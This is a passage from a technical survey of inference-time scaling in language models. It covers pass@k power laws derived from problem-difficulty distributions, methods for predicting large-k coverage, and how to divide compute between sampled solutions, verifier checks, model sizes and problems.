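For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is negligible unless p is very small. Only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that there f(p) ≈ c·p^(a−1), for some constants c and a. Substituting z = kp gives

R(k) ≈ c·k^(−a) ∫ e^(−z) z^(a−1) dz = c·Γ(a)·k^(−a)

The remaining integral is a constant, Γ(a), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. So failures fall as k to the power −a. When failures are few, they nearly equal the negative logarithm of coverage, so the exponent h in the earlier formula equals a. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires a density of this form near zero.

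Other distributions of p give other curves. If every problem has the same p, or if no p lies below some minimum, the average failure rate also falls exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which very hard problems exist but become so rare towards p = 0 that failures fall faster than any power of k, though more slowly than exponentially. Something similar explains one exception in the data on harmful requests. The smaller Llama 3 model complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no group of requests with p close to zero, and its failures fell faster than a power law.

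A real test set has a finite number of problems, so a power law can hold only over a range of k. At large enough k, the hardest solvable problem accounts for nearly all the remaining improvement, and the curve becomes exponential. Problems with p = 0 stay unsolved at any k.

The calculation also applies only where failures are already rare. According to its fitted curve, Pythia-70M still fails on about three quarters of MATH problems after 10,000 samples, so the theorem cannot explain why the formula fits there. *DecompRL* (2026) interprets the formula in a way that covers the whole range. If difficulty is log(1/p), roughly the logarithm of the number of attempts a problem needs, then the exponentiated power law corresponds to a Gumbel distribution of difficulty. This distribution arises when taking the largest of many random quantities, which could mean that each problem has several sources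 of difficulty and the worst one determines how hard it is. Nobody seems to have tested this against the problems themselves.

### The Beta distribution

A Beta distribution makes the calculation exact. It is a flexible family of densities for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, a and b (which have no connection with the allocation exponents of the Chinchilla study):

f(p) = p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

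B(a, b) is the number that makes the total probability equal to 1, that is, the integral of p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. A small a puts many problems close to p = 0. To get the average failure rate, multiply the density by (1 − p)^k and integrate. The extra factor merely raises the power of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + k − 1, so the integral has the same form as before, with b + k in place of b:

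R(k) = B(a, b+k) / B(a, b)

Writing B in terms of gamma functions turns this into

R(k) = [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] · [Γ(b+k)/Γ(a+b+k)] ≈ [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] · k^(−a)

where the last step uses the fact that Γ(b+k)/Γ(a+b+k) approaches k^(−a) as k grows. The parameter b affects the level of the curve but not its slope.

With a = 0.3, taking ten times as many samples multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−0.3), or 0.50. If b is 1, for example, the exact failure rates are 77 per cent with one sample, 44 with ten, 22 with 100, 11 with 1,000 and 5.7 with 10,000. Each halving takes ten times the compute of the one before, and cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes about 2,200 times as many samples.

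Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already fitted a Beta model to the published coverage curves and found exponents of around 0.35. The fitted distributions imply that a single sample succeeded between 2 and 15 per cent of the time, leaving aside the ceiling that Levi added for problems the model can never solve. Levi calls the average failure rate after k samples the "inference loss". Like the loss in Chinchilla, it falls as a power of compute, at least when k is large and the ceiling is close to 100 per cent, because compute for a given model grows almost in proportion to the number of samples.

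Levi also tried another explanation, in which all problems are equally hard but samples resemble one another, so each new one adds less than the last. This also fitted the curves well when k was large. A coverage curve alone is therefore not enough to establish that difficulty varies. Schaeffer and colleagues used success counts on individual problems, which do provide evidence that it varies.

Actual failure rates stay fairly close to a power law over a wide range of sample counts. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, the failure rate falls from 33.1 per cent with 16 samples to 17.1 with 100 and 6.7 with 1,000, giving exponents of 0.36 and then 0.41. At 10,000 samples the rate is 1.6 per cent and the exponent for the last step is 0.63, but this exponent is very uncertain because only two problems remain unsolved. On CodeContests, the larger Llama model's failure rate falls only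 from 84 to 71 per cent between 16 and 1,000 samples, an exponent of 0.04. With 10,000 samples, it found no correct program for 87 of the 140 problems.

These exponents depend on both the model and the test set. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers aim for a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers find such curves worth reporting. Training also affects coverage. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a simple linear model in which more training data changes the group of hardest cases and therefore the coverage curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) expresses pass@k directly as a function of training compute and k.

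### Predicting many samples from few

Drawing 10,000 samples for every problem takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to predict pass@1,000 from, say, 50 samples per problem. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) examines the usual methods. The most common is to estimate pass@k for each small k, fit a straight line to the estimates on logarithmic axes, and extend it to large k. This violates the assumptions of ordinary regression, because the estimates all come from the same samples and some are much noisier than others. The line may also follow a term that becomes negligible at large k. For example, if the failure rate is A/k^α + B/k^β, with A much larger than B but α larger than β, the first term dominates at small k and the second at large k.

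Their own method fits the distribution of difficulty directly to the raw counts, without using the curve. If p follows a Beta distribution, the probability of s successes in n attempts has an exact formula, the beta-binomial, and the method picks the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. A problem with no successes in 50 attempts then suggests that p is small, not that it is zero. The researchers also allocate samples unevenly, because easy problems provide almost no information about results at large k. Each new sample goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator, they derived the ideal number of samples per problem, which is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1). This number is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.0005 when k is 1,000.

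The method was tested on MATH, CodeContests and a set of harmful requests, with 10,000 attempts per problem used to establish the true pass@k. Its predictions were the closest to the true values across the models and datasets, for budgets averaging between one and 100 samples per problem and for k up to 1,000. The earlier Beta fit by Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorted problems into bins by their estimated success rate per attempt, p, put too much weight on very hard problems and underestimated pass@k.

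The straight-line method did worst and often predicted success rates above 100 per cent. Kazdan and colleagues write this method as a regression of the logarithm of pass@k on the logarithm of k. The 2024 formula, however, takes one more logarithm and can never exceed 100 per cent, so these impossible forecasts are not evidence against it. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues could not separate the benefit of uneven sampling from that of the better fit. In simulations, uneven sampling helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones.

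*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) derives a mathematical limit on how much any method can recover from few samples. The probability of any given number of successes in n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree n. Pooled counts from n samples per problem therefore determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ over the distribution of difficulty. The average of (1 − p)^k, which determines pass@k, involves powers up to p^k. When k is larger than n, different distributions can generally produce the same counts but different values of pass@k, and this ambiguity can be reduced only by taking more samples per problem, not by adding problems.

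Singh and Singh then calculated the size of this gap in the 2024 data. For the smaller Llama model on MATH, counts from 16 samples per problem are compatible with any failure rate between 0.09 and 16.8 per cent at k = 1,000, and the actual rate is 6.7 per cent. With 64 samples, the range shrinks to 6.6–6.8 per cent. These ranges leave out the noise from having only 128 problems, so a real forecast would be less certain.

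Assuming a Beta distribution gives a single forecast instead of a range, but that forecast can be badly wrong. From 64 samples per problem, the beta-binomial fit predicts 8.7 per cent failures for that model, about a third too many. For the larger model on GSM8K, it predicts 0.001 per cent when the true figure is about 0.2 per cent. Nearly all of those failures come from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem more than a fifth of the time, and no Beta distribution can fit a single outlier like that.

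### Coverage and delivered success

Without an outside check on answers, the success rate the user gets can be far below coverage. Brown and colleagues compared the two for the smaller Llama model on MATH. Coverage rose from 82.9 per cent at 100 samples to 98.4 per cent at 10,000. They tried three ways of choosing an answer: majority voting, best-of-N, and a vote weighted by the verifier's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most rose from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

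With many samples, the vote goes to the model's most probable answer, so the success rate approaches the share of problems on which that answer is correct. Coverage approaches the share on which the model has any chance of producing the correct answer. In the two-problem example, suppose that the right answer to the easy problem is more common than any wrong one, while some wrong answer to the hard problem turns up in a fifth of the samples. Voting then solves only the easy problem, so its success rate levels off at 50 per cent, while coverage passes 80 per cent.

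A verifier's mistakes impose a similar limit. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and one in 100 wrong ones, and the user picks at random from those it accepts. On the hard problem, 1,000 samples contain on average one correct solution and about ten wrong ones that the verifier accepts, so the user's choice is right about 9 per cent of the time. Drawing 100,000 samples makes coverage on that problem almost certain but leaves these proportions unchanged. To do better than even odds, the verifier would have to accept fewer than one in 1,000 wrong solutions. In general, it must accept wrong solutions less often than the model produces correct ones. This is hardest on the problems that extra samples bring within reach, because correct answers are rarest there.

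The correct solutions do seem to contain sound reasoning that a better verifier could recognize. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller model's GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, and found the reasoning sound in more than 90 per cent of them. Most of those for the hardest problems were sound too, so the model was rarely just guessing.

The external checks for code were not fully reliable either. About 11 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail it on another. Of 122 CodeContests problems that came with Python solutions, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Such faults change p, because p is the chance of passing the whole evaluation, including the time limit, the answer-extraction program and the tests. An exponent fitted with the faulty tests may therefore not hold once they are repaired.

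## Dividing samples between solutions and verifications

When a generative verifier picks the answer, the inference budget has to cover S solutions and V verifications of each. Singhi and colleagues looked for the best division between the two and describe their method as an extension of Chinchilla to inference. They also compared verification with a plain majority vote at equal compute and found that their division is worth using only at some budgets.

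### The cost of a solution and its checks

In their set-up the same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, writes both the solutions and the verifications, so every token costs 2N FLOP. If a solution has T_S tokens and a verification has T_V, then S solutions take S·T_S tokens, and V verifications of each take a further S·V·T_V. The total compute is

2N·(S·T_S + S·V·T_V) = 2N·T_S·S(1 + λV), where λ = T_V/T_S

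The factor 2N·T_S is the compute for a single solution. Taking that as the unit leaves

C = S(1 + λV)

With λ = 2, for example, generating eight solutions and verifying each one four times takes 8 × 9 = 72 units. Majority voting uses no verifications (V = 0), so the same 72 units would allow 72 solutions.

Singhi and colleagues took λ from the length limits they set, not from measured lengths. They capped solutions to mathematics problems at 1,024 tokens, and verifications at 2,048 tokens for fine-tuned verifiers (λ = 2) and 1,024 for a model that verified from a prompt alone (λ = 1). If the true ratio differs, nearly all budgets with a large V are off by the same factor, which changes the level of a fitted law more than its exponent.

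The formula also leaves out the compute a verifier needs to read a solution before judging it. Reading a solution takes about as much compute as writing it, but software can do this once and reuse the result for all V verifications. With λ = 2, reading each solution once raises the total compute by a third when V = 1 but by less than 2 per cent when V = 32.

### From success curves to exponents

The fits use 128 problems drawn at random from the MATH test set and three models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned the two smaller models as verifiers but not the largest. For the training data, each model generated four solutions to each of 7,500 other problems, and GPT-4o, given the reference solution, generated four verifications of each solution. The researchers kept only verifications with the correct verdict and balanced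 approvals and rejections. A solution's score is the probability the verifier assigns to the verdict "Yes" at the end of its reasoning, averaged over the V verifications. Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score.

For each of the smaller models, they drew up to 128 solutions per problem and 128 verifications per solution, for a total of up to 2.1 million verifications per model. For the largest model, the limit was 64 of each. The procedure has six steps and closely follows Approach 1 of the Chinchilla study.

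| Step | Approach 1, for training | Singhi and colleagues, for inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix one quantity and raise the other | Fix N and train on more tokens | Fix S and add verifications |
| 2. Plot performance against compute | Loss against training FLOP | Success rate against S(1 + λV) |
| 3. Smooth and interpolate | One curve per training run | One curve per value of S |
| 4. Find the best choice at each budget | The N with the lowest loss | The S with the highest success rate |
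| 5. Fit a power law | N_opt ∝ C^a | S_opt ∝ C^a |
| 6. Treat the other quantity | Fit D_opt ∝ C^b to the D that goes with each best N | Repeat steps 1 to 5 with V fixed and S rising, to get V_opt ∝ C^b |

One large set of samples is enough to measure all the smaller settings. To estimate the success rate for k solutions out of n recorded ones, sort the n by score, best first, and number them from zero. Solution i is the top scorer in a random group of k if the group contains it and nothing ranked above it. The probability of that is

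(n−i−1 choose k−1) / (n choose k)

The success rate of best-of-k is the sum of these probabilities over the correct solutions. For example, if only the second-ranked of four solutions is correct, best-of-2 succeeds a third of the time.

Inference is easier to study than training in this respect because verifications have no schedule. The first eight of 128 verifications are equivalent to eight requested separately, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues needed training runs with several schedule lengths for each model size.

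Singhi and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a toy figure in which each curve has a fixed S. With λ = 1, a budget of 64 units allows 32 solutions with one verification each, 16 with three, eight with seven, or four with 15. The curve for S = 8 is the highest at this budget, so S_opt = 8. Between about 128 and 256 units, the curve for S = 16 is the highest, so S_opt stays at 16 and all the extra compute goes into verification, raising V from seven to 15. S_opt therefore rises in jumps. A power law fits a straight line through these jumps on logarithmic axes, and the coarse steps and small test set add error to its slope.

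### What the exponents mean

The fits give a larger exponent for solutions than for verifications with all three models.

| Model | Verifier | λ | Exponent for S (a) | Exponent for V (b) | Ratio a/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 2 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompted | 1 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 1.6 |

Suppose the best setting for the Llama 8B model at some budget is eight solutions with four verifications each. If the budget becomes 16 times larger, S should grow by a factor of 16^0.57, or 4.9, and V by 16^0.39, or 2.9. The new setting is about 39 solutions with 12 verifications each.

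Singhi and colleagues summarise their result as a rule that solutions should scale 1.5 to 2 times faster than verifications. This range refers to the ratio of their exponents, not the ratio of S to V. For the Llama 8B model, S increases 2.8-fold each time V doubles. The ratio of exponents for Qwen is 2.3, which is outside the stated range.

Chinchilla's two exponents were nearly equal. The difference may loosely fit the two-term formula for a shortfall, in which the quantity that reduces its own term more slowly has to grow faster. If that formula applied here, the number of solutions would have to grow faster because extra verifications soon remove most of the error they can, while extra solutions keep solving harder problems. But no one has derived the success rate of best-of-N in this form, and the two quantities probably interact, since a larger pool of solutions gives a flawed verifier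 more chances to accept a wrong one.

### Whether the exponents fit the budget

Singhi and colleagues fitted the two exponents separately, so nothing forced the results to agree with the cost formula. They do not report a check of this, but one follows from C = S(1 + λV). Taking logarithms gives

ln C = ln S + ln(1 + λV)

Raising V by one per cent raises 1 + λV by less than one per cent, because the 1 does not change. The exact proportion is

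w = λV/(1 + λV)

which is also the share of the compute that goes to verification. If S grows as C^a and V as C^b, the two sides can grow at the same rate only if

a + w·b = 1

With λ = 2, w is 0.67 for one verification and 0.94 for eight, and it approaches 1 as V grows. The table shows the w required for each pair of exponents. The last column shows how much the cost actually rises if someone starts from eight solutions with four verifications each and follows the rule for a budget 16 times larger.

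| Model | a + b | Value of w needed | Matching V | Actual rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 1.10 | None | 13.3-fold |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.07 | 0.78 | 1.8 | 18.2-fold |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.12 | 0.72 | 2.6 | 19.2-fold |

For the Llama 8B model, no value of V satisfies the identity, because w cannot exceed 1, and following its rule leaves about a sixth of the new budget unused. The other two pairs satisfy the identity only at about two or three verifications per solution, and following them with more verifications exceeds the budget. These errors are modest over a 16-fold range, but they compound. With the 70-billion-parameter model and a large V, following the rule over a 1,000-fold increase would use about 2.3 times the budget.

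The Chinchilla study avoids the problem because its cost is a product of N and D, so the best D follows from the best N. Here the extra 1 prevents S and V from both following exact power laws. If S follows one, so does 1 + λV, and V approaches a power law only when V is large.

A planner can stay within the budget by using one fitted exponent and calculating the other quantity from the cost formula. For large V, using the fitted exponents for S gives exponents for V of 0.43, 0.25 and 0.31, in the order of the table. Using the fitted exponents for V gives 0.61, 0.68 and 0.57 for S. The ratio of the S exponent to the V exponent is then 1.3 to 1.6 for the Llama 8B model, 2.1 to 3.0 for Qwen, and 1.3 to 2.2 for the largest model. Solutions grow faster than verifications whichever exponent is used, but the second decimal place of the exponents does not mean much.

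### Verification against a majority vote

Earlier studies compared verifiers with voting at the same number of solutions, which makes verification look efficient because it leaves out the compute used to verify. With 32 verifications per solution, the fine-tuned Llama 8B model matched the success rate of voting on MATH with a quarter as many solutions. But at λ = 2, each solution takes 65 units of compute instead of one, so the total compute is about 16 times as large.

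Singhi and colleagues compared voting with verification at equal compute, using up to 256 solutions and 32 verifications of each. Voting did better at low budgets and stopped improving at about 128 solutions. Verification needed eight times as much compute to match it, presumably with fewer than 32 verifications per solution, and 128 times as much to gain 3.8 per cent. The largest setting they ran uses 16,640 units of compute, or 130 times as much as a vote over 128 solutions, so the gain was probably measured at or near the top of the range they tested.

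| Solver and verifier | Problems | Compute to match voting | Compute for the reported gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Almost double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA | Not stated | 256× | 2.5% |
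| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, and the GPQA test consisted of 64 graduate-level science questions. QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, could write up to 32,768 tokens for each solution and each verification, so its smaller multiples apply to a unit that takes much more compute.

Verification helped most on hard problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, the fine-tuned Llama model with 32 verifications did up to 30 per cent better than voting, in relative terms. The most common answer is more often wrong on hard problems, but a good verifier can still pick out the correct one.

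Verifier quality also shifts the break-even point. The fine-tuned Llama 8B verifier matched the success rates of one that was only prompted with up to 16 times less compute, even though its verifications were allowed to be twice as long. In most settings, verifiers needed at least 32 verifications per solution to give good results. Singhi and colleagues take this as a sign that single verifications are noisy, and they expect better verifiers to need fewer.

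These results limit how the exponents can be used. The six steps consider only settings with at least one verification, so they find the best way to verify at each budget, even where not verifying would be better. If the eightfold figure counts from the point where voting levels off, the Llama verifier matches voting at roughly 1,000 units. A planner with a smaller budget should set V to zero and use voting. The fitted line still includes some of these smaller budgets, since the smallest setting with λ = 2 uses only three units.

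A more recent paper, *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026), also finds no clear advantage for verification. It tests a system that rewrites a solution as a series of small steps, has language models judge each one, and answers only if they approve every step. The system used about as many output tokens per problem as eight ordinary solutions. It answered 35 per cent of 100 GPQA questions and got 87.6 per cent of those right. A vote over eight solutions, with its agreement threshold set so that it also answered 35 questions, got 82.9 per cent right. The 95 per cent interval for the 4.8-point difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so either method could be the more accurate. A vote over 30 solutions answered 41 questions and got 92.7 per cent right, but used 1.57 times as many tokens as the verifier, counting both input and output.

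### How much each check adds

Whether a verification is worth its compute depends on how much evidence it provides, which varies greatly between verifiers. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured this evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how often the verifier approves a correct solution divided by how often it approves a wrong one. They took four samples per problem from small models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. On GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was correct 77.8 per cent of the time (odds of about 3.5 to 1), and an answer with one vote was correct 9.7 per cent of the time (about 0.11 to 1). A user therefore needs evidence that multiplies the single-vote answer's odds by about 32 to prefer it.

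When a small model checked its own solutions, its approval had a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH. Acting on its verdicts lowered the success rate by 2.2 to 3.3 points compared with a vote of four, depending on the test set. With the same prompt and solutions, a single check by the stronger model gpt-oss-120b had likelihood ratios between 12 and 49 and raised the success rate by 3.5 to 5.9 points. When that model could judge in its own way instead of filling in a structured form, the gains rose to between 5.6 and 12.7 points.

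The stronger model has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them on each token, so by the 2N rule it needs no more compute per token than is typical for these solvers. This violates the assumption behind C = S(1 + λV) that verification improves only when the solver checks more often. But Agrawal and colleagues did not compare their method with a vote of eight at similar compute, or with having the stronger model solve the problems itself. They think a vote of eight is unlikely to close the gap, because the fourth sample added at most 1.4 points. If the stronger model's own answers were better than the ones it selected, there would be little reason to have it check a weaker model's work.

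Using a different model as the verifier seems to help in general. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that verification by a model from a different family often improves results more than self-verification, and that the gain shrinks as the solver and verifier produce more similar solutions. Models also tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. As models become stronger, they get better at checking models from other families but worse at checking themselves. The best number of verifications may therefore differ between a model that checks its own solutions and a pair of different models.

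Repeated checks could make up for weak ones if every verdict were independent. The likelihood ratios would then multiply, and eight approvals with a ratio of 1.6 each would give a combined ratio of 43, enough to overturn a three-to-one vote. But a verifier that wrongly approves an answer once will often approve it again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studied this using eight language models to judge solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight judges.

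This affects the limit that a verifier's mistakes place on the success rate. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, and let T and F be the chances that the judges accept a correct and a wrong solution. With many samples, a random pick from the accepted ones is correct with probability

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

More checks improve this limit only if they reduce F relative to T. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to a majority of nine raised T from 0.931 to 0.955 but raised F proportionally more, from 0.507 to 0.534. The measured success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, nine verdicts cut F by a quarter and raised T by 7 per cent, and the success rate rose by 1.2 points with four solutions and 4.8 points with 64.

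With these judges, the exponent for V on MATH-500 would be close to zero, whereas Singhi and colleagues found 0.32 to 0.43 on problems from the same source. Iyengar drew each verdict from a randomly chosen judge and took a majority, while Singhi's team sampled one verifier repeatedly and averaged its scores. Either difference could affect the exponent, which suggests that it depends on the particular verifier as much as on the kind of problem.

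Iyengar also used the exponents for the Llama 8B model, 0.57 and 0.39, as a fixed rule for new problems, starting from one verification at the smallest budget. Over the 64-fold range of budgets, this raises V to about five. On MATH-500 the rule came within 0.05 points of the best division chosen in hindsight, and on GPQA it fell 1.20 points short. The MATH-500 result is weak support for the exponents because performance there depended little on the division, and using one verification at every budget lost only 0.10 points. On GPQA, where the division mattered more, the rule did better than using one verification at every budget (2.58 points short) or nine (3.84). A method that fitted a model of the judges' errors to a small labelled sample of problems lost 0.02 points.

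In another of Iyengar's tests, the same rule lost about 12 points on MATH because it used the strongest model as the solver. When the compute budget was small, a single sample from that model exceeded the limit, so the system submitted no answer. Iyengar notes that these tests show how well the rule transfers to other settings and do not contradict the original result.

### Cheap verifiers combined with voting

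The argument against verification at low budgets is that generating a written argument for every verdict takes too much compute. A discriminative verifier, the older kind, avoids this by reading a solution once and outputting only a score. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained such a verifier from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They collected ten solutions by different models to each of 32,000 mathematics problems and dropped the problems on which all ten were right or all ten wrong. They then trained the verifier to score each correct solution above the wrong ones for the same problem.

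The small verifier scored solutions from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on average, and scoring all of them took 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or 2 per cent as much. Heimdall, a strong generative verifier, took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ to check them once. In the cost formula, λ is therefore about 0.02 for the small verifier and 1.55 for Heimdall. Running the small verifier again would return the same score, so V stays at one. Almost the whole budget then goes to solutions, which leaves little to decide about how to divide it.

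Used alone, the cheap verifier was worse than voting on three of four test sets. With 32 solutions on AIME 2025, voting succeeded 66.6 per cent of the time and best-of-N only 60.8. To guard against wrong solutions with very high scores, Montgomery and colleagues combined the scores with the vote in two ways. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and takes the answer with the largest total. Pessimistic verification takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty for having few votes:

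average score − α·ln N/(n_a + 1)

Here N is the number of solutions, n_a is the number that gave answer a, and α is 0.5.

The earlier example of ten attempts shows why this can work. Two attempts give the correct answer, 18, five give 26, and three give other wrong numbers. Suppose the verifier scores each solution that gives 18 at 0.9, each that gives 26 at 0.3, and one of the other three at 0.95. Voting returns 26, and best-of-N returns the answer scored at 0.95. In the weighted vote, 18 gets 1.8, 26 gets 1.5, and the best-of-N answer gets 0.95, so 18 wins. The pessimistic scores are 0.52, 0.11 and 0.37, which also favour 18.

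| Method, with 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The gains over voting are small but require almost no extra compute. They also raise a question about the comparison by Singhi and colleagues, whose generative verifier chose answers by score alone, without access to the vote counts. Part of its disadvantage may therefore come from the selection rule rather than the compute that verification requires.

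Montgomery and colleagues removed that handicap by using the pessimistic rule with Heimdall too. Heimdall, the generative verifier, did best with two verifications per solution, but the low-compute hybrid was still ahead on AIME 2025 at every budget below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That budget allows about 35 solutions with the low-compute verifier, or eight or nine with two Heimdall verifications each. At larger budgets, extra solutions helped less and less, and Heimdall moved ahead. This break-even point is far below the compute, equivalent to 1,000 or so solutions, that Singhi's Llama verifier probably needed on MATH, although each AIME solution is much longer. Heimdall is a larger model than Singhi's verifier, was trained specifically to verify by reasoning, and was combined with the vote.

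The hybrid's reported advantage of 15.3 per cent applies to a limit of 13.8 minutes on one processor. By the paper's own timings, the generative system can write and check only one solution in that time, while the hybrid can use about 16. With two more minutes, the generative system can handle four, and the advantage falls to 2.8 per cent. Still, the hybrid's verifier compares even better on time than on FLOPs. It scored 32 solutions in 1.7 seconds, while generating them took 24 minutes and two rounds of Heimdall took 57 minutes, because hardware can process existing text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time.

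### Checking only where the answer is in doubt

A rule for S and V treats every problem the same, but verification cannot change the outcome when all the samples agree. Agrawal and colleagues called their stronger checker only when the four samples disagreed. They skipped it on 74 per cent of GSM8K problems, but on only 10 per cent of problems in JEEBench, a set of harder questions from Indian engineering entrance exams. The model's unanimous answers were wrong on 46 per cent of the skipped JEEBench problems.

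*CoBa* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) varies both the number of solutions and the amount of verification. The system starts with two solutions, and an 8-billion-parameter model scores each one. If at least 60 per cent of the solutions agree and the score is high, it stops sampling. Otherwise it adds solutions one at a time, up to eight, and a 14-billion-parameter model examines only the four most promising. Across five test sets and three solvers, it averaged 85.13 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.12 for a vote over 16 solutions, and used 59 per cent less compute, measured as tokens multiplied by model size. Compared with a vote over eight solutions, it was 0.6 points more accurate and used 18 per cent less compute.

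Some of this saving comes from stopping early rather than from verification. In the same experiments, a simpler rule that stopped sampling early and used no verifier reached 83.5 per cent with about half the compute that Zhou and colleagues needed to reach 85.13 per cent.

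## Dividing inference compute among model sizes, attempt lengths and problems

The rules for S and V apply once three other choices are fixed: which model writes the solutions, how long each attempt can be, and how much of the budget each problem gets. Researchers have studied all three by measuring performance for many divisions of a budget and keeping the best, but few then fitted a power law.

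### A small model sampled often

By the 2N rule, k samples of T tokens each from a model with N parameters take

C = 2NkT

so a model with a fifth of the parameters can write five times as many samples. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, asked which model size gives the lowest error rate at each budget. They fine-tuned five Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K. For each size they doubled the number of samples step by step and chose the answer by weighted voting, with scores from a separate reward model (a verifier that outputs only a score). This gives one curve of error against compute per model, and the lowest curve at a given budget identifies the best size. It is Approach 1 of the Chinchilla study with samples in place of training tokens.

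Each curve falls and then flattens. The small models do best at first, but they also flatten first, and the larger models then overtake them. Wu and colleagues fitted a line to the best sizes:

log₁₀ C = 1.19·log₁₀ N + 2.03

Solving for N gives N_opt ∝ C^0.84, so the total number of tokens grows only as C^0.16. The table applies the fit to three budgets highlighted in the paper. The last column assumes 165 tokens per solution, roughly the number implied by the study's compute figures for other models.

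| Budget (FLOP) | Best model size | Tokens written | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁴¹, or 2.2 × 10¹² | 0.46 billion | 2,400 | 15 |
| 2⁴⁴, or 1.8 × 10¹³ | 2.7 billion | 3,300 | 20 |
| 2⁴⁷, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 15 billion | 4,600 | 28 |

With a budget 64 times larger, the best choice is a model 33 times larger and fewer than twice as many samples. The larger model size is an extrapolation, since the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues' paper is best known for concluding that a small model sampled often can beat a large one. That is true until the small model's results level off with more samples, and they think most practical budgets fall short of that point. But by their fit, most of any additional compute should go into a larger model.

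The curves flatten because voting converges quickly. Wu and colleagues proved that if a model's most probable answer to a problem leads the next one by δ in probability, a vote over n samples misses that answer with probability at most a constant times e^(−nδ²/2). Coverage usually keeps rising for much longer, so a fit to coverage would probably favour small models over a wider range of budgets.

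They also compared two sizes of Llemma, a model specialised in mathematics, on 500 MATH problems. With 32 samples per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model got 41.0 per cent right by majority vote and 43.5 per cent by weighted vote. The 34-billion-parameter model got 39.9 and 41.0 per cent with eight samples, which took about a fifth more compute. At roughly eight times these budgets, the larger model did better by weighted vote, scoring 46.7 per cent with 64 samples against the smaller model's 45.5 per cent with 256.

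These compute figures leave out the reward model. The paper lists the same FLOP for a plain vote as for a weighted one, although the weighted vote also requires a 34-billion-parameter reward model to read every solution. The reward model uses about five times as much compute to read a token as the smaller Llemma uses to write one. Including the reward model raises the total for the smaller model's 32 samples from 1.3 × 10¹⁴ to about 7.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and for the larger model's eight samples from 1.5 × 10¹⁴ to 3.0 × 10¹⁴. The smaller model then keeps its advantage only in the plain vote, where it leads by five or six problems out of 500.

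Leaving out the compute used for scoring matters even more for the Pythia fit. When it is included, a sample from the smallest Pythia model takes three quarters as much compute as one from the largest, so there is little reason to use the small model. The exponent of 0.84 therefore applies to a system whose verifier uses no compute. A verifier as small as the one Montgomery and colleagues trained would nearly meet that condition.

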